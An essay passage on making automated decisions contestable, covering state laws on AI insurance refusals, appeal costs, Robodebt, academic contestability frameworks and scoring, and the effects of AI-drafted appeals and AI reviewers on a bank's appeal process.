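### A person for every refusal

Several American states have tried to stop insurers from leaving refusals of medical care to automated systems. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a doctor or another competent health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary, after considering the patient's own circumstances. Texas's SB 815, from September 2025, bars the companies that review requests for insurers from using an automated system to make any part of such a refusal. From July 2026, Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review each refusal individually. State insurance laws generally don't cover health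 plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those.

Approvals and refusals can be treated differently because a patient rarely needs to contest an approval, and an insurer that approves too much can look for the mistake itself. Medicare's WISeR programme provides some evidence that people catch mistakes at this stage, since doctors in Texas approved more than half of the requests that had failed the first stage. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews suggest that requiring only a signature achieves little.

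These laws may also work by making refusals more expensive, whereas PxDx made them cheaper for Cigna. If every refusal takes ten minutes of a doctor's time, an insurer has less reason to refuse cheap treatments, even if the doctor judges no better than the software. Insurers would also approve some unnecessary care, and everyone who pays premiums would share the cost.

The proposal fails when places are limited. An employer with ten vacancies and 1,000 applicants can't let software choose the ten without also letting it reject the other 990. The proposal would also be expensive for the bank, which would need 6,250 full-time employees to spend half an hour on each of 100,000 refusals a day.

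### Waiting until someone has heard the challenge

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a welfare agency had to offer a hearing before it stopped someone's payments, and that the hearing had to suit the person's "capacities and circumstances". Landau and colleagues cite this passage in support of notices that people can understand. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require a hearing before disability benefits were stopped.

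The cost of continuing to pay benefits during appeals depends on how many people lose. Suppose an agency's software decides to stop 1,000 benefits of €200 a week, 300 people appeal, and each appeal takes four weeks. Paying all 300 until their appeals are decided costs €240,000. If 180 of them win, the agency owed them €144,000 of that anyway. Protecting those 180 people from a month without income therefore costs the remaining €96,000, or about €530 each, less whatever the agency can recover.

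Every extra week an appeal spent in the backlog would also cost the agency money, so it might save by hiring more reviewers. But some people would appeal only to keep the payments going, and those who had to repay the money could end up in debt.

Delaying a decision's effect until an appeal is heard would not help the loan applicant, who has nothing to keep in the meantime. It could do harm if a platform had to leave a fraudster's account open.

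### Which cases deserve a slower decision?

A decision-maker that can't afford to review every refusal can apply the earlier cost test to each case. Suppose a review costs €20, and leave aside reviewers' mistakes. If a wrong refusal costs the applicant €1,000, the review is worthwhile when it has more than a 2 per cent chance of correcting a wrong refusal. If a wrong refusal would cost her €50,000 because she would have to give up her home, the threshold falls to one in 2,500. High stakes can therefore justify a review even when the system appears almost certain.

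Bank staff could instead review scores close to the threshold, or cases in which equally good models disagree. Neither method would reliably find the applicant whose debt record was out of date. Her recorded score of 16 is outside a review band of 18 to 22, and ten models given the same wrong debt figure might well agree. Robodebt's calculation would not have looked uncertain either.

Choosing uncertain cases for slower decisions can also be unfair. Disagreement between models tends to affect minority groups more, so people in those groups would more often wait for an answer that others get immediately. A short deadline for the slower decisions would limit that harm.

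### Reopening similar cases

The Australian tribunal corrected Robodebt's false debts one at a time. If the department had been required to reopen similar cases, the first successful appeal would have led it to search for everyone else whose income it had averaged.

The decision-maker needs to recognise when several challenges have the same cause. Landau and colleagues recommend monitoring how many challenges a system attracts and what they are about, because a high rate may mean the agency should redesign the system or stop using it. They also want every system to have an "off-ramp", a way for the agency to stop automating decisions if people can't contest them well enough. The reasons for successful challenges are a more reliable warning than the number of challenges, which also depends on how many people know they can appeal. If a bank's reviewers record a cause for each reversal, and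 60 of a month's 500 reversals have the cause "debt already repaid", the bank knows to check how its system handles repaid debts.

The bank could write to everyone with two late payments close together and ask whether illness was the cause, since software can't find other applicants who were in hospital. Writing to 20,000 people at one cent a letter would cost €200, although someone would have to read the replies.

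If a duty to reopen cases meant that the bank had to reconsider 9,000 refusals worth €1,000 each after losing one appeal, it would have up to €9 million at stake and would probably fight that appeal much harder. It might instead quietly approve that one loan before anyone ruled on the cause, much as the Australian department cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt after she sued. The duty would therefore have to apply whenever the decision-maker reversed a decision because of a shared fault, even without a ruling.

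### Contestability by design

Most of these proposals apply only after the system has made a decision. Kars Alfrink and colleagues argue that people should also be able to intervene while designers are still building the system. Their definition of contestable AI, which *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) repeats, requires systems to be "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle".

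Their framework has five features:

- safeguards that limit what the system can do alone
- controls for correcting or overriding it
- explanations
- a way to request human review
- tools that let outsiders examine the system.

It adds six practices for developers, from assessing likely harms in advance to accepting outside oversight. Involving affected people early could prevent many appeals. Before Robodebt produced any debts, a casual worker shown the plan could have explained that her income varied from one fortnight to the next.

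*Contestable Camera Cars* acknowledges that nobody had validated the framework and that it lacked the guidance and examples practitioners would need to apply it. The framework also includes little about volume. An organisation could follow it by offering human review to everyone and still have a backlog of 30,000 requests.

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer focus on the argument about a single decision. In their framework, Algocate, a challenge or a justification has to refer to a norm, a standard for good decisions that is independent of the system. The loan applicant might cite a bank policy of disregarding payments missed through illness. The bank could not justify its decision by saying "Your score was 16", because that only repeats the output. The weakness is that somebody has to write the norms and decide which takes priority when they conflict. A bank that writes its own norms can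 leave out the ones most likely to help applicants.

### Software that takes part in the argument

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should themselves receive objections, respond to them and correct their own faults. It criticises existing explanation methods for giving one answer and allowing no follow-up questions.

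In their example, a bank refuses anyone who has not been in continuous employment, and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant given an attribution would learn only that her career break counted against her. If she could see the intermediate rule, she would learn that the bank treats parental leave like any other break, which would give her much stronger grounds for complaint. If her complaint succeeded, the bank could add an exception for parental leave to the rule, and later applicants would benefit too.

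Computational argumentation represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. In one simple version, the software accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats the process with the arguments that remain. The dispute about the hospital stay might contain four arguments:

- **A:** Refuse the loan, because two late payments predict that she won't repay.
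- **B:** She missed both payments while in hospital, so they don't predict this. (B attacks A.)
- **C:** She has not proved that she was in hospital. (C attacks B.)
- **D:** Her discharge letter gives the dates. (D attacks C.)

With only A and B, the refusal fails. C defeats B, so adding C makes the refusal stand again. Adding D defeats C and restores B, so the refusal fails again. Software could work this out for thousands of applicants in seconds.

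The difficult part comes earlier, when someone decides whether B is a good reason to disregard A. A caseworker needs half an hour for that judgement, and the software can't make it just by following the attacks. But once the bank has accepted B from one applicant, it could accept the same argument from others who send a discharge letter. At high volume, reusing accepted arguments is probably how the method would save the most time.

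Leofante and colleagues' position paper does not report a test with real applicants. They expect complete systems to take considerable engineering work, including software that can handle very large sets of arguments. The system would also have to turn an applicant's letter into arguments, and could do so incorrectly.

### Can contestability be scored?

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) reviews 92 papers and proposes a formal definition of contestability as a property of AI systems that lets affected people challenge, scrutinise and influence either immediate results or future decisions. This is broader than the ability to change a past decision, since a system that only improved its future decisions could also qualify.

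They also propose a Contestability Assessment Score between 0 and 1. The organisation answers a questionnaire about eight properties, and the score is

Σ λ × (points / maximum points)

where λ is the weight of each property. Explainability has a weight of 0.30. Openness to challenges, record-keeping and safeguards have 0.12 each, adapting to feedback and auditing 0.10 each, and ease of contesting and the quality of explanations 0.07 each.

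Moreira and colleagues apply the score to three examples and estimate how much each score would rise with easier and harder improvements. Their totals for the loan and news systems are lower than the sums of the items they list.

| System | Now | With easier changes | With harder changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray diagnosis | 0.551 | 0.622 | 0.927 |
| Loan scoring, stated total | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
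| Loan scoring, sum of the items | 0.513 | 0.801 | 0.960 |
| News recommendations, stated total | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| News recommendations, sum of the items | 0.376 | 0.540 | 0.872 |

The arithmetic would be easy to correct, but adding the properties together is a more serious problem, because a high mark for one can make up for another that is missing entirely. A system that nobody could challenge would lose at most the 0.12 for openness and the 0.07 for ease, so it could still score 0.81, far more than the loan system, which does accept appeals. Multiplying the parts would be more realistic, because a challenge fails if any necessary step is missing.

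The weights are also higher for explanations than for procedure. Replacing approximate explanations with a readable model adds 0.15, while giving applicants a clear timeline for their appeal adds 0.007. In the loan example, appeals often take more than 30 days. A system can get full marks for adapting if its developers regularly retrain it in response to feedback, even if they never reopen the decisions the old version got wrong.

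The formal definition includes how often challenges succeed for the group that succeeds least, but the score omits this. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective and that their framework doesn't fully address extremely fast systems, for which they suggest audits after the event. The questionnaire is still a useful checklist. It covers, for example, whether appeals are free, whether people can make them in several languages and whether the organisation publishes past success rates.

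### AI-written appeals

Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Claimable use AI to draft appeals against American health insurers. These tools could be most valuable to people who can't get other help. Landau and colleagues note that people on low incomes find it especially hard to contest government decisions, often can't afford a lawyer, and compete for very limited free legal help.

The success rates of these services are hard to interpret. A service that won four appeals in five against Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024 would have done no better than average. It might also have raised its success rate by turning away people with weak cases. A better test would be to offer the tool to a random half of a group of refused patients and compare how many wrong refusals each half got corrected.

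If the tools work, reviewers will have far more to read. Take the earlier example of a bank with 10,000 wrong refusals among 100,000, and suppose AI drafting leads 20 per cent of the wrongly refused people and 10 per cent of the others to appeal.

| | Without AI drafting | With AI drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Justified appeals | 500 | 2,000 |
| Unjustified appeals | 900 | 9,000 |
| Cost of reviewing all appeals | €28,000 | €220,000 |
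| Cost per corrected error | €56 | €110 |
| Time per appeal with the original staff | 30 minutes | Under 4 minutes |

The bank could correct four times as many errors, but only if it hired nearly eight times as many reviewers. With the original staff, each appeal would get so little time that people with a good case might do worse than before.

AI drafting also means that a long, careful letter no longer shows that the writer put much effort into it, a clue reviewers may have relied on. A draft may even contain invented facts. A short form for identifying the wrong fact and attaching one document as proof would be easier for the applicant to complete and for the bank to check than two pages of generated prose.

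### AI reviewers

The bank may be tempted to have AI review the appeals too. At the earlier price of €10 per million tokens, reading a 1,000-word appeal and writing a short answer would cost about 1.5 cents. Reviewing all 11,000 appeals would cost €165 instead of €220,000.

A reviewing model similar to the one that made the decision may repeat its mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong about 10 per cent of applicants. Both would be wrong about only 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) if their mistakes were independent, but about 10 per cent if they made the same mistakes, in which case the review would correct nothing. Models can share mistakes because they learned from the same records, rely on the same features or come from the same underlying language model. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues found that even different companies' products can be wrong about the same cases.

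A different model can repeat the original mistake if it receives the same information. Any accurate model could refuse the loan applicant if its data showed a debt of €10,000 that she had already halved, so the reviewer needs her proof of repayment more than a new algorithm. To test an AI reviewer, the bank could mix 200 refusals it knows to be wrong in with the real appeals and count how many the reviewer reverses. The test should include several kinds of mistake, because a reviewer may be good at finding wrong entries and still ignore a hospital stay.

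Another possibility is to run every application through a second, independently built system and send disagreements to a person. If each system wrongly decided 10 per cent of applications, and their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18 per cent (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A person would see every case that only one system got wrong. If the systems shared all their errors, they would never disagree, and no mistake would reach a person. A low rate of disagreement can mean that both systems are accurate or that both have the same faults.

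EU law requires some human involvement in these challenges, but banks and platforms could let software grant appeals and require a person to make any rejection. If the software missed a good case, a person would still read it. That person should decide before seeing the software's opinion, because people in a hurry tend to accept AI advice. Banks would also have to watch appeals for text written to manipulate the software, and check large approvals before paying out.

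### What does contestability cost everyone else?

Challenges may raise prices or slow service for other customers, though the extra expense can be small. In the earlier example, better refusal letters raised the bank's daily cost of reviewing appeals to €58,000. If the bank handled 300,000 applications a day, that would be 19 cents per application. It could still approve people instantly, and only those whose cases it held for review would wait longer.

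People may also use what they learn to game the system. An applicant who pays off €5,000 of debt because the bank told her to becomes a better risk. If she instead moves the debt to a lender that doesn't report it, her score rises just as much, but she is no better a risk. The bank can ask for proof of repayment, but it can't easily detect a debt that no one reports. That is a reason to check some applications more closely, but not a good reason to hide from every applicant what the bank has recorded about her.

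Trade secrets are a stronger objection to what-if access than to showing people their own data. If the bank returned a score for each altered record, four well-chosen queries would reveal the whole loan formula, which has three weights and one constant. If the bank returned only "approved" or "refused", 20 answers could distinguish at most about a million possibilities (2²⁰), far too few to copy a model with hundreds of features. A competitor could pool many customers' queries, so the bank might still need to watch for coordinated use.

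Privacy can conflict with contestability too. A letter that lists someone's debts reveals those debts to anyone who opens it. A secure online account avoids this, but many people in Michigan never saw the unemployment agency's questions because they no longer checked their accounts. To reopen old cases, the bank must also keep detailed records about millions of people, which a thief could steal. Deleting the records after the deadline for appeals would reduce that risk, but the bank would then lack the evidence to review old cases if someone later discovered an error that affected many of them.

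Landau and colleagues accept that some AI techniques may be incompatible with contestability, and say that agencies should not use them in some contexts. They wanted the US government to adopt binding standards for federal agencies and federally funded programmes, building on a 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.
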